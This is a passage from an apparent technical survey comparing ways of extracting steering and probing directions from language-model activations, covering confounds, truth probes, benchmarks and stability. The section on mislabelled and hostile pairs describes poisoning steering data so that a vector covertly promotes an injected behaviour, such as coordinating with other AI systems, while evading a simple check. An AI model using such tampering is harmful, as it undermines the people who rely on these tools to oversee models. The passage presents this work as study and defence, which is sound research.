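Nuisances of this kind also occur in unmodified data. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* argues that contrast-consistent search is unreliable on datasets whose pairs differ in more than one respect, and offers a way to detect such datasets. Centred difference PCA uses the matrix *C* = *T* + *B* − (*R* + *R*ᵀ), where *T* and *B* are now the covariances of the two groups of answers and *R* is again the covariance between the members of a pair. The paper's main variant drops *T* + *B* and finds the leading eigenvectors of −(*R* + *R*ᵀ). A direction then scores highly only if one member of a pair tends to be above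 average along it when the other is below. If the pairs isolate a single contrast, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest.

The paper tested this on nine datasets with Llama 2 7B. For Amazon product reviews, where contrast-consistent search gave the same accuracy on every run, one eigenvalue stood out from the rest. The eigenvalues were closer in size for the datasets where the method's accuracy varied between runs.

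COPA, one of the difficult datasets, asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The most extreme activations along the first eigenvector suggested that it followed sentiment. For instance, after a host serves dinner, the guests can be gracious or go hungry, and the implausible ending is also the unhappy one. The second eigenvector predicted the plausible answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the 68% of the best run of contrast-consistent search. The sentiment interpretation is based on inspecting examples, so it is less certain than if sentiment had been planted. But the case closely resembles Banana and Shed, because the first eigenvector seems to follow a confound, here an accidental one, and the second follows the intended feature.

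The same paper also reports how well each of the first five components of difference PCA separates true answers from false ones. Some of its results, with those of the variant that drops *T* + *B*, are as follows:

| Dataset | Token | First component | Best later component | First eigenvector without *T* + *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Answer | 100% | 57% (fifth) | 100% |
| Comparisons | Full stop | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 93% |
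| Cities | Answer | 99% | 63% (second) | 99% |
| Cities | Full stop | 51% | 97% (second) | 99% |
| Amazon | Answer | 94% | 54% (fifth) | 94% |
| Amazon | Full stop | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |
| COPA | Answer | 54% | 71% (second) | 53% |

Moving the reading position by one token, from the answer to the full stop after it, dropped truth from first place to second or fourth, even though the text and labels were the same. Removing *T* + *B* solves the problem in the three full-stop rows, which suggests that the nuisance there was a direction with large variance in both groups. It doesn't help with COPA, where sentiment switches between the two answers.

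For the same reason, the method would probably not have caught Banana and Shed. The planted feature also took opposite values in the two members of a pair, so it would have scored well on this criterion. If it was much stronger than sentiment, it would also have produced the single large eigenvalue that is supposed to be reassuring. Farquhar and colleagues similarly prove that, for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some classifier tracks that property and achieves the best possible score on the objective of contrast-consistent search. The proof doesn't show that training would find this classifier or that it could be linear. Several large eigenvalues are therefore a useful warning, but a single large eigenvalue doesn't show which contrast the researcher has found.

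### Truth and negation

Negation occurs naturally in text, but researchers can vary it as precisely as a planted confound by inserting the word "not". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) used negation to investigate why classifiers trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", fail on negated ones. They collected true and false statements on six topics, added a negated version of each, and recorded Llama 3 8B's layer 12 activation at the last token of each statement.

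They model each activation as

topic mean + τ*t*₁ + τ*pt*₂

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *t*₁ is a general truth direction. The vector *t*₂ also separates true from false, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of sentence. In tests on topics left out of the training data, *t*₁ ranked true statements above false ones almost perfectly for both kinds. Along *t*₂, the ranking was almost perfect for affirmative statements and almost perfectly reversed for negated ones.

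If a share *f* of the statements is affirmative, with truth balanced within each kind, the mean of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones is

2*t*₁ + 2(2*f* − 1)*t*₂

With only affirmative statements, this is 2*t*₁ + 2*t*₂, a mixture that may not work on negated statements. An equal split of affirmative and negated statements removes *t*₂ completely, while a dataset that is three-quarters affirmative leaves half of it. The experiments agree with the formula in the cases that both cover. A direction learned from affirmative statements about cities also worked for affirmative statements about science, but not for negated statements, and adding negated statements to the training data solved the problem.

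Balancing does not help every estimator. If a researcher pairs each true statement with a false one of the same kind and subtracts the false from the true, the differences are 2(*t*₁ + *t*₂) for affirmative pairs and 2(*t*₁ − *t*₂) for negated ones, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, with polarity in place of topic. Centring removes 2*t*₁, so the first component is *t*₂, which reverses true and false for half of the statements. Better balancing therefore makes centred difference PCA lose more of the general truth direction.

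Bürger and colleagues' PCA avoids this. They subtracted each topic's mean from its statements, averaged the true and false statements separately, and ran PCA on these averages, which is similar to pair-centred PCA. The first two components had cosines of 0.98 with *t*₁ and 0.97 with *t*₂, and together explained over 60% of the variance in these averages. They explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, so the larger figure depends on using the truth labels to average out other variation.

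*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* repeated the result with Llama 2 and the city statements. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether the claim without "not" was true, and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones.

Projecting *t*₁ and *t*₂ out of the activations shows what remains after accounting for polarity. True and false statements about cities were still linearly separable, but the direction that separated them did not work for other topics. Bürger and colleagues infer that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth, and they use equal numbers of statements per topic to keep these features from dominating. They also found that adding statements joined by "and" to the training data made the remaining structure generalise to such statements on other topics, so they claim only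 that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

A classifier built on the balanced data also performed well on other data. The researchers tested it with 26 role-play scenarios, which they gave to Llama 3 8B both with and without an incentive to lie. The classifier distinguished lies from truthful replies with about 94% accuracy, but this figure covers only the 104 of 208 replies that one of the researchers judged unambiguous.

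### Projecting the mean shift

Bürger and colleagues knew which property to balance. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to remove nuisances that nobody has labelled. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, takes the mean shift towards a concept and keeps only the part of it that lies in a subspace similar to the one cPCA would choose. (They abbreviate the name to CCS, which elsewhere usually means contrast-consistent search.)

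The method needs one target class, such as texts about islands, and *N* other classes. It first averages the class means to get a grand mean. For the target class, let *m*ₜ be its mean minus the grand mean. The scatter of the class is the average of (*h* − grand mean)(*h* − grand mean)ᵀ over its activations *h*, which works out as

*S*ₜ = covariance within the class + *m*ₜ*m*ₜᵀ

The scatter *S*ⱼ of every other class has the same form. The subspace consists of the *k* leading eigenvectors of

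*A* = *S*ₜ − (α/*N*) Σ *S*ⱼ

where α is the contrast weight. If these eigenvectors are the columns of *W*, the steering vector is

*v* = *WW*ᵀ*m*ₜ

Unlike cPCA, this method measures every class from a common centre, so a uniform shift counts towards the target's score. The final vector also has a definite sign, because it is a filtered version of the shift rather than an eigenvector.

How much the shift counts depends on the number of other classes. With only one other class, the grand mean lies halfway between the two classes, and both scatters contain the same term for the shift. At α = 1 these terms cancel, and *A* is the matrix that cPCA would use. With nine other classes that share a single mean, 80% of the squared shift remains at α = 1. Consistent with this, Xenos and colleagues found that performance on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards narrow concepts, rose markedly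 when they added 5 to 10 other concepts to the single concept-free class. Performance peaked at 20 other concepts and declined at 50.

To test whether the projection removes a confound, they planted one in the data for ten AxBench concepts. They clustered the instructions by their activations into five topics and built two training sets of the same size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from one topic. They then steered with the unprojected shift *m*ₜ, with the projected vector *v*, and with an "oracle" that used the topic annotations to subtract the topic direction from *m*ₜ. A language model judged the steered text for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the three ratings combine into a score from 0 to 2.

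| Steering vector | Score with natural topics | Score with skewed topics | Cosine with the topic direction, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprojected shift | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Projected shift | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | – | 0.583 | 0 |

The value of 0.62 follows from the projected vector keeping 88% of its score, and the oracle's cosine is zero by construction. The unprojected vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. The projected vector was almost perpendicular to the topic direction and closed most of the gap to the oracle without using any topic labels.

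This is good evidence that a skew in topic can distort a mean difference and that the projection can correct it. However, the test favours the method, because the topics came from clustering activations, which tends to find confounds that correspond to clear directions. A confound such as a habit of hedging might be spread over more directions and be harder to remove.

The repair also depends on having other labelled classes that contain the topic. Suppose a topic feature is 1 for texts on that topic and 0 for the rest, and that 90% of the target texts and 20% of the texts in each of nine other classes are on the topic. The topic direction then scores about 0.49 in the target and 0.165 in the others, so its net score is negative only if α is about 3 or more. At α = 1, the method may well keep it. If the topic never appears in the other classes, α would have to exceed 90 to make the net score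 negative. The method therefore applies almost no penalty to a nuisance found only in the target class, because the nuisance enters the matrix in the same way as the concept.

In the wider benchmark, Xenos and colleagues steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on AxBench concepts, the Big Five personality traits, basic emotions and truthfulness. With tuned settings, their method outperformed all six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task. With *k* fixed at 32 and α at 1, it still did best in 10 of them. The benchmark had no planted nuisance, but projecting an ordinary mean difference onto the subspace still raised its AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 points. Twenty-three people also rated 296 responses, and the five methods in that study ranked in the same order as they did under the language model's ratings. A plain instruction in the prompt scored higher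 than the method on AxBench, with 0.97 against 0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Suppressing nuisances may not account for all of these gains. For three of the seven emotions on the Llama model, the tuned α was 0, which puts no penalty on the other classes, so the subspace came from the target's scatter alone. On truthfulness, five of the six tuned settings had α = 1. If truthful and untruthful sentences were the only two classes in that task, the shift between them had no influence on the choice of subspace, yet Llama's score rose from 51.8 without steering to 80.3 with it. Keeping only directions in which the target varies strongly may help steering for reasons unrelated to confounds.

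Xenos and colleagues add that the scatter matrices need enough examples of every concept. With few examples, the method has the same problem as cPCA in directions where the other classes' examples vary little.

### Mislabelled and hostile pairs

In the skewed data, about 90% of the examples came from one topic. A different problem arises when a minority of pairs are wrong because a labelling program made mistakes or someone tampered with the data. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted up to 40% of the pairs for six behaviours, including power-seeking, survival instinct and resistance to correction. They used three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 pairs, with 800 for computing the mean difference and 200 for testing it.

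Replacing some contrastive pairs with strings of random characters had little effect on steering towards the original behaviour until the corrupted share passed 10 to 20%. The same was true of swapping the labels of some pairs, and of replacing some with pairs for a different behaviour.

A short calculation explains why swapped labels do so little. If a share *f* of the pairs has the wrong labels, each of these contributes its difference with the opposite sign, so the mean difference becomes on average

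(1 − 2*f*)*m*

which has the same direction as *m* but is shorter. At 20% it has 60% of its original length, and at 40% it has 20%. The measurements show this pattern, with a large loss of length and only a small change in direction. A researcher who tunes the steering strength after computing the vector can compensate for most of the loss. Random text also mainly shortened the vector.

Replacing a fraction *f* of the pairs with pairs for another behaviour rotates the extracted direction. The mean difference becomes (1 − *f*)*m* + *fm′*, where *m* and *m′* are the mean differences for the original and injected behaviours. The cosine between the directions for resistance to correction and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems was −0.67. At that cosine, if the two vectors are equally long, replacing 10% of the pairs rotates the result by only 5 degrees, but replacing 30% rotates it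 by 24 degrees and nearly halves its length. Anderson and colleagues rotated steering vectors directly and found that they remained effective within a cone around the original direction, so a small rotation may do no visible harm.

A moderate amount of hostile data could escape notice. In several of the experiments, the vector still steered the model towards the original behaviour while also promoting the injected one. Scores on a small general knowledge test barely changed. The attack isn't fully reliable, since the injected behaviour sometimes failed to appear with the two larger models.

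Anderson and colleagues tested only the mean difference, but difference PCA should respond differently to swapped labels. They can change only the sign of the direction in the uncentred version, and could even help the centred version, because mixed labels create variance along the shift *m* between the two sides of a pair. If a fraction *f* of the labels is swapped, this variance is 4*f*(1 − *f*)|*m*|², which is zero with perfect labels and 64% of |*m*|² at *f* = 0.2. Shuffling the order within pairs has the same effect.

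The researchers protected the mean difference by replacing each class mean with a robust estimate, which limits the influence of outliers. Lee and Valiant's estimator worked best. It uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data, then averages again with less weight on points farther out. With random text, it matched the uncorrupted result up to 30% corruption. With swapped labels, it came close, mainly by restoring the vector's length, but fell short at 40%. It also countered most of the effect of injected behaviours whose vectors pointed roughly away from the original.

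The estimator was less dependable when the two behaviours were similar. The wealth-seeking and power-seeking directions have a cosine similarity of 0.77. When the researchers injected power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, the estimator gave less weight to genuine examples and moved the vector closer to the injected behaviour. Other robust estimators mostly matched the corrupted mean, and some found no outliers at all. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to activations that don't follow the bell-shaped distribution these methods assume, and to having more dimensions than examples. But increasing the training pairs tenfold, to 8,068, did not solve the problem.

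Robust estimation offers little protection against an ordinary confound. It assumes that most of the data is sound, so if 90% of the sycophantic replies are short, the estimator may discard the long ones as outliers and make the direction worse.

### What matching, balancing and projection remove

Matching removes anything that adds the same vector to both members of a pair, even if the researcher never thought of it. But it fails if the nuisance changes how the model represents the contrast, as the planted words did. It also can't remove a property that varies with the answer, such as the sentiment of the endings in COPA.

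Balancing can deal with both of these problems for the mean difference if the researcher knows which property to balance. Bürger and colleagues included negated statements because earlier classifiers had failed on them. In COPA, a researcher could add items in which the unhappy ending is the plausible one until sentiment no longer predicted the answer, but sentiment could still be the first component of difference PCA.

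Projection can repair data already collected, but it also removes any part of the behaviour that lies along the nuisance direction. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.5, projecting out the nuisance removes a quarter of the behaviour's squared length and leaves a vector 30 degrees from the true direction. The researcher must also estimate the nuisance direction from runs in which the nuisance varies and the behaviour does not. If every compromised reply is short and every intact one is long, the contrast data contain no such runs. The researcher then has to collect long sycophantic replies or short corrections before any of these methods can separate length from sycophancy.

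## Comparisons with the mean difference and other estimators

Several studies have compared the mean difference, PCA and other methods on the same data, and their results seem to conflict. Much of this apparent conflict arises because "PCA" refers to different computations. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, includes three: the first component of both classes together, of the positive class alone, and of the differences between pairs. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses another, the first component of the activations for a concept after subtracting a baseline.

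### The best constant shift

Shawn Im and Yixuan Li make the most direct case for the mean difference in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They look for the one vector *v* that, added to every negative activation, brings it as close as possible to its positive partner. They prove that the mean difference *m* gives the smallest average squared distance. The reason is a standard identity:

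average of |δᵢ − *v*|² = |*m* − *v*|² + total variance of the differences

The last term doesn't depend on *v*, so the best choice is *v* = *m*, whatever the noise looks like. However, "best" here means closest in activation space, and the model's behaviour may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. The result also covers only constant shifts, which are the same for every prompt.

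The direction of greatest variance may differ from the shift between negative and positive activations, as Im and Li show with data on corrigibility. They plotted the activations with each method's direction as the horizontal axis and the strongest remaining component as the vertical axis. The mean difference and a trained classifier both separated positive from negative activations along the horizontal axis. With difference PCA, the two groups differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the extracted one, so moving an activation along the extracted direction would do little to shift it from one group to the other.

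They then steered a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth-seeking and survival instinct. The averages over the seven are as follows:

| Estimator | Steering towards | Steering away | Free-text change | Change where already aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 71.1% | 22.6% | 1.09 | −27.4 |
| Difference PCA | 53.0% | 41.5% | −0.05 | −5.5 |
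| Pooled PCA | 53.0% | 44.8% | 0.24 | −6.3 |
| Classifier | 56.2% | 33.1% | 1.65 | +7.6 |

The first two columns give the probability of the multiple-choice answer that matches the behaviour. The mean difference did best on all seven behaviours in both directions. The third column compares GPT-4's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, of free-text answers with the vector added and subtracted. By these ratings, the mean difference did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three. The classifier's higher average comes mostly from a change of 7.58 on corrigibility.

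These results probably exaggerate the weakness of PCA. The PCA vectors had length one, while the mean difference was not rescaled, and all methods used the same multipliers, from 0.5 to 3 for multiple choice and 1 for free text. If the typical gap between the two groups were 10 units, the PCA vector could move an activation by at most 3 units. On refusal, difference PCA scored 64.5% when steering towards the behaviour and 63.0% when steering away, so the vector had almost no effect. We can't tell from the scores whether it pointed the wrong way or was just too short. Im and Li also chose layer 13 based on experiments with the mean difference.

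The corrigibility plot is better evidence about direction, since the separation it shows doesn't depend on length. The answer letters may explain it, since Im and Li follow the set-up of Panickssery and colleagues, in which the activations also reflect the letter. If the corrigible answer is A in some questions and B in others, the letter adds to some differences and subtracts from the rest. As with the topic in the two-dimensional example, centring would then leave the letter as the main source of variance. The letter would probably also dominate pooled PCA, which fits the fact that the two PCA methods scored within half a percentage point of each other on every behaviour when steering towards it. (When steering away, they differed by 11 to 12 points on two behaviours.)

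Im and Li describe difference PCA as undefined when all the differences are equal, so they mean the centred version, with the positive member of each pair always first. Their results therefore don't count against the uncentred version, or against centred PCA on shuffled pairs.

The last column of the table gives the change, in percentage points, on questions where the unsteered model already favoured the matching answer. The mean difference made these answers much less likely, by 53 points for survival instinct, while the classifier made them more likely for every behaviour. Im and Li attribute the harm to the mean difference's objective, which covers only how to move negative activations. An activation that is already in the right place gets the same push and may overshoot.

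### Unpaired data and directions found without labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, on classes of text that do not form pairs. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of which express it. In the detection task, a method scores new texts for the concept, including difficult negatives that use a related word in another sense. In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while the researchers add the direction, and a language model scores the answers from 0 to 2, as in the test with skewed topics.

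Two of the methods use PCA, but neither applies it to the differences within contrast pairs. The one labelled "PCA" takes the first component of the positive activations after subtracting their mean, so it never uses the negative class. The other, a version of the representation engineering method labelled "LAT", splits all the activations into random pairs regardless of class, scales each pair's difference to length one, and takes the first component of these differences. Apart from the scaling, this amounts to pooled PCA, because the covariance matrix of differences between randomly drawn activations is twice that of the activations and so has the same eigenvectors.

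| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA, positive class | 0.652 | 0.105 |

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the activations, and its weights serve as the direction. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one vector jointly for detection and steering. For prompting, they asked a language model to rate the text in the detection task, and put a written instruction before the prompt in the steering task. They gave the extracted directions equal length and tuned the strength for each concept, so the comparison avoids the length problem in Im and Li's experiments.

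The PCA methods did badly at detection, as expected, since they don't use the labels. They still beat chance, perhaps because a concept is stronger in some tokens than in others, which adds to the variance within the positive class. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between using the positive class alone and using both classes for either PCA method. This suggests that the shift between the classes was too small a part of the total variation to affect the first component.

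The detection scores of the other methods may be inflated. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and the Gemma model wrote the negative ones, so the mean difference includes any difference in style between the two models. A classifier that used word counts instead of activations reached an AUROC of 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this score to statistical biases in generated text.

The probe matched the mean difference at detection but steered less than half as well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe learns from all the training activations, not just the two class means, and can therefore separate the classes better. It does this partly by correcting for noise. Suppose two entries of the stream have the cigar-shaped Gaussian noise of the earlier example, with variance 5 in each and covariance 4, and a concept raises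 the first entry by 4. The mean difference lies along the first entry and ranks a positive example above a negative one 90% of the time. The best linear classifier uses the direction (5, −4) and ranks them correctly 98% of the time, because subtracting part of the second entry cancels much of the noise in the first. But this direction is 39 degrees from the concept's actual effect. Adding it to the residual stream would also lower the second entry, which the concept doesn't change.

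### Controls for a subspace

A subspace can appear to represent a property only because it contains the strongest directions in the activations. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) checked for this while studying how models represent language. They used 7,500 mathematics problems, each in eleven languages, and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and built four kinds of subspace.

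Their difference PCA takes each activation, subtracts the average over all translations of the same problem, scales the result to length one, and runs centred PCA. With only two languages, this would be pair-centred PCA apart from the scaling, so centring doesn't remove the consistent shift between languages. The class-mean method averages the activations for each language and finds the directions, at most ten, in which the eleven averages differ. Label-free PCA uses all the activations, ignoring language and problem. The last subspace consists of random directions.

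The random subspace control shows how well an arbitrary subspace of the same size would do. Label-free PCA tests the directions of highest variance, chosen without using language labels. Without this second control, a researcher could easily credit the labels for a result that high variance alone explains.

Punglia and colleagues first measured how much of the difference between two translations of a problem lies in each subspace, as a share of its squared length. Random directions captured almost nothing, 2.8% even with 100 of them in one of the tests. On a second set of 250 problems, at the middle layer where the class means captured least, ten components gave the following results for two of the models:

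| Model | Difference PCA | Class means | Label-free PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 29.6% | 24.0% | 26.5% |
| GLM-Z1 | 39.5% | 32.8% | 34.6% |

Difference PCA also captured more than label-free PCA in the other two models, but using the matched translations added only 3 to 5 percentage points, and the class means did worse than label-free PCA. The large gap between difference PCA and random directions is therefore mostly a sign that language is a major source of variation.

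A second test removed each ten-dimensional subspace from the activations and checked whether a classifier trained beforehand could still identify the language. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

| Model | Difference PCA removed | Class means removed | Label-free PCA removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 44.1% | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | 29.6% | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
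| R1-Distill | 92.5% | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1 | 49.4% | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |

In three of the models, the drop was larger than with the random control, but removing the label-free components did at least as much damage. The drop therefore doesn't show that the researchers had located the models' representation of language. A classifier retrained on the edited activations still identified the language correctly at least 99.7% of the time in every condition, so none of the subspaces contained all the information about language.

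Punglia and colleagues then edited Qwen2.5 while it solved problems, testing 37 configurations based on the class means or difference PCA. Removing part of the language subspace in the middle layers is supposed to help the model reason in languages it handles less well. They counted an answer as a success only if it was correct and in the language of the problem. The unedited model succeeded 62.6% of the time. The best result, 64.2%, came from removing one class-mean direction. The model gave the most correct answers in a configuration that used ten class-mean directions, but it often switched language, and its success rate fell to 53.8%.

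Difference PCA captured more of the translation differences than the class means did in every model, but it didn't produce the best edit. The 1.6-point gain is only weak evidence for class means because the researchers chose the configuration on the same problems they used to evaluate it. They also didn't include the label-free or random subspaces among the 37 configurations, so it's unclear whether the gain depends on finding language directions.

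### Results in favour of PCA

In the study that introduced contrastive covariance steering, a PCA baseline scored higher than the mean difference on AxBench concepts, with 0.49 against 0.41 on Qwen3-8B and 0.53 against 0.48 on Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite order at the neighbouring layer of Gemma-2-9B, with 0.128 for PCA and 0.322 for the mean difference. The absolute scores are not comparable because the studies used different sets of concepts and different rules for setting the steering strength.

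Both PCA baselines analyse only the positive class. Wu and colleagues keep one component, while Xenos and colleagues choose between 1 and 32 for each concept. On Qwen, Xenos and colleagues used more than one component for 32 of the 50 concepts. For five of the others, the best steering strength was zero, so PCA steering did no better than not steering the model.

All the additive methods in the study inject a single vector, so the researchers must have combined the components, but they don't say how in their description of the baseline. Adding components with arbitrary signs would be unlikely to steer well, so they may have projected the mean shift onto the components instead. If so, the baseline is a filtered mean difference, and its success, like that of the contrastive projection, shows that filtering helps, not that variance is a better guide than the mean.

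The advantage also depends on tuning and on the test. PCA beat the mean difference on personality traits and emotions with Llama and Qwen, but lost on both with Gemma. Xenos and colleagues note that, on emotions, PCA overtakes the mean difference only when each emotion has its own best strength. When they average the results at each strength, PCA falls well below it. The mean difference also did better in 20-turn conversations on five AxBench concepts. At the start, 36% of replies steered with the mean difference were fluent and on the concept, against 9% with PCA. By the end, the shares had fallen to 10% and 4%. The PCA replies remained fluent but rarely mentioned the concept, while the mean difference produced increasingly repetitive text.

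Their version of representation engineering scored 0.33 on Qwen, worse than the mean difference. It subtracts the mean of the reference class from every target activation and takes the first singular vector without centring the results. That vector therefore reflects the full shift between the class means, but also all the variation within the target class.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) is a more direct counterexample to Im and Li, because it applies PCA to positive-minus-negative differences and finds this the strongest method in its main comparison. Removing the PCA component from mean steering vectors also lowered steering success in every model, by 8 to 22 percentage points for vectors averaged over the prompt and the answer. Some of the mean vectors' effect therefore came from the direction that PCA found. This result is expected if the behaviour dominates the differences,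 because uncentred PCA and the mean difference then give nearly the same direction. Centred PCA could also succeed if the behaviour's effect varied in strength.

The computations that these studies call PCA, or name after a method based on it, treat the mean shift very differently:

| Study and label | What it decomposes | Role of the mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| Im and Li, "RepE" | Paired differences, centred | Removed |
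| Im and Li, "Top PC" | All activations together | Competes with shared variation |
| Wu and colleagues, "PCA" | Positive class, centred | Removed |
| Wu and colleagues, "LAT" | Differences within random pairs | Competes with shared variation |
| Punglia and colleagues, "DIFFPCA" | Translations minus their average | Kept |
| Xenos and colleagues, "PCA" | Target class, centred | Removed before PCA |
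| Xenos and colleagues, "RepE" | Target class minus reference mean | Kept |
| *Where Steering Signals Come From*, "Diff-PCA" | Paired differences | Depends on centring |

The mean difference is the better default for extracting a single vector from labelled data. It uses the labels, has a definite sign and length, and needs fewer pairs than PCA when the shift is weak. PCA sometimes works better, so a researcher with enough data should test both, scaling the vectors to the same length and allowing the same amount of tuning for each. Without labels, the mean difference can't be computed, but PCA on matched pairs is a reasonable choice.

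### When a subspace adds something to the mean

One vector may not be enough if the behaviour fails in several distinct ways. Suppose an assistant can be sycophantic in two ways, each accounting for half the pairs. Endorsing a false claim moves its activation by (4, 0), and dodging the question moves it by (0, 4). The mean difference is (2, 2), which works well for monitoring because both failures score equally high along it. But subtracting it from a run that endorsed the claim leaves a shift of (2, −2), so the activation is still 2.8 units from the intact one, compared with 4 before. Removing both dimensions would restore the intact activation after either failure, provided the intact activation is zero in those dimensions.

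Uncentred difference PCA finds this plane with two components. Centred difference PCA finds only the direction (1, −1), which distinguishes one kind of sycophancy from the other. Adding the mean difference recovers the plane, as in the mean-aware subspace of He and colleagues.

The mean difference can also miss failures that cancel out. If a model is overconfident in half the runs and underconfident in the other half, and the two errors move the activation in opposite directions, the mean difference is zero. Uncentred PCA can still find the axis of these shifts, and the squared projection onto it would detect both errors.

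PCA can't distinguish a second kind of failure from a nuisance such as topic or length, because both appear as variation between pairs. If the researcher can label the kinds of failure, computing a separate mean difference for each is a simpler way to build the subspace, and it doesn't require the failures to account for more variance than the nuisances.

A subspace may also help when a single kind of failure has effects that differ by prompt. In Im and Li's objective, the mean difference leaves an error equal to the total variance of the paired differences. The first *k* centred components could reduce this error by the sum of their eigenvalues, but only if the intervention used the right amount of each component for each prompt, which adding a fixed combination can't do. Ablation does vary by prompt, because it removes however much of each component the current activation contains, but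 that amount may not match the effect of the failure. The edits by He and colleagues also depend on the current activation. Most of their improvement came at ranks 4 and 8, although the best language edit needed only one direction.

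## Stability under resampling, new prompts and new layers

Two researchers could study sycophancy in the same model with the same estimator and still extract different directions, because they wrote different questions, worded the prompt differently or read different layers. Some of these differences are harmless, but others mean that at least one of the directions is wrong. To tell them apart, a researcher varies one of these choices, repeats the extraction and measures how much the direction changes.

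### Measuring agreement between two fits

The simplest test is to split the pairs at random into two halves, extract a direction from each, and compute the cosine between the two directions. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so for principal components the test uses the absolute value of the cosine.

The cosine between the directions from the two halves understates how accurate each direction is. Independent errors are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions, so this cosine is roughly the product of each estimate's cosine with the direction that unlimited pairs would give. In the earlier isotropic example, with a shift of squared length 10 and 200 pairs in each half, the two mean differences have a cosine of 0.33, which puts them 71 degrees apart, although each is 55 degrees from the true shift. The square root of the cosine between halves, here 0.57, is therefore a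 better estimate of each half's accuracy than the cosine itself.

The bootstrap avoids halving the data. It repeatedly draws 200 pairs with replacement from the original 200 and refits the direction on each draw. The spread of the refitted directions gives an interval. But the draws share pairs, which makes mean differences look too stable. When the data are pure noise, two bootstrapped mean differences have a cosine of about 0.5, whereas two from separate samples have a cosine near zero.

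PCA has the opposite problem. A draw of 200 pairs usually includes some pair at least four times. In the isotropic example, that pair alone puts an energy of about 82 along its own direction, while the leading component of the original sample has only 33.5. The refitted component follows the repeated pairs, so PCA looks less stable than it is. Both problems shrink if the noise occupies few dimensions, but split halves avoid them altogether. Bootstrap intervals are more trustworthy for a score on held-out pairs. If several pairs come from one question, they are not independent, so the researcher should resample questions.

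For a subspace of rank *k*, a convenient score is the average squared cosine of the principal angles,

trace(*PP′*) / *k*

where *P* and *P′* are the matrices that project onto the two subspaces, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces of rank 8 in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.002, but this is too easy a baseline. The label-free subspaces that Punglia and colleagues used as a control are a fairer one.

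### Why component numbers mislead

When neighbouring eigenvalues are close, the eigengap bound allows the components to mix or change places. Suppose the first fit returns the behaviour direction as component 1 and the topic direction as component 2, with almost equal eigenvalues. Here are three possible results of a second fit:

| Second fit | Cosines, matched by number | Principal angles | Subspace score |
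|---|---|---|---|
| Both components mix behaviour and topic | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0° and 0° | 1 |
| Topic first, behaviour second | 0 and 0 | 0° and 0° | 1 |
| Topic first, reply length second | 0 and 0 | 0° and 90° | 0.5 |

In the first row, the new components are 0.6 × behaviour + 0.8 × topic, and 0.6 × topic − 0.8 × behaviour. Each is 53 degrees from the old component with the same number, but together they span the same plane as the old pair.

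The last two rows have the same cosines when components are matched by number, although the second fit kept the behaviour in one and lost it in the other. Pairing each component with its closest counterpart would correct the swap but not the mixture, where the best available cosine is 0.8. Principal angles handle both the swap and the mixture.

### Variation between inputs and datasets

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that averages can hide a lot of variation. They extracted mean-difference vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets, using the chat versions of two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They added each vector at seven strengths and measured the gap between the model's logits (raw scores) for the two answers. They defined steerability as the slope of this gap against the strength.

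The slope varied widely between questions within every dataset. In several datasets it was negative for almost half the questions, so the vector made the intended answer less likely on those questions. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, but the corrigibility vector still worked better when the matching answer was B, and the self-awareness vector worked better when it was A. Balancing the letters keeps a constant letter direction out of the mean difference, but it doesn't ensure that the vector has the same effect in both formats.

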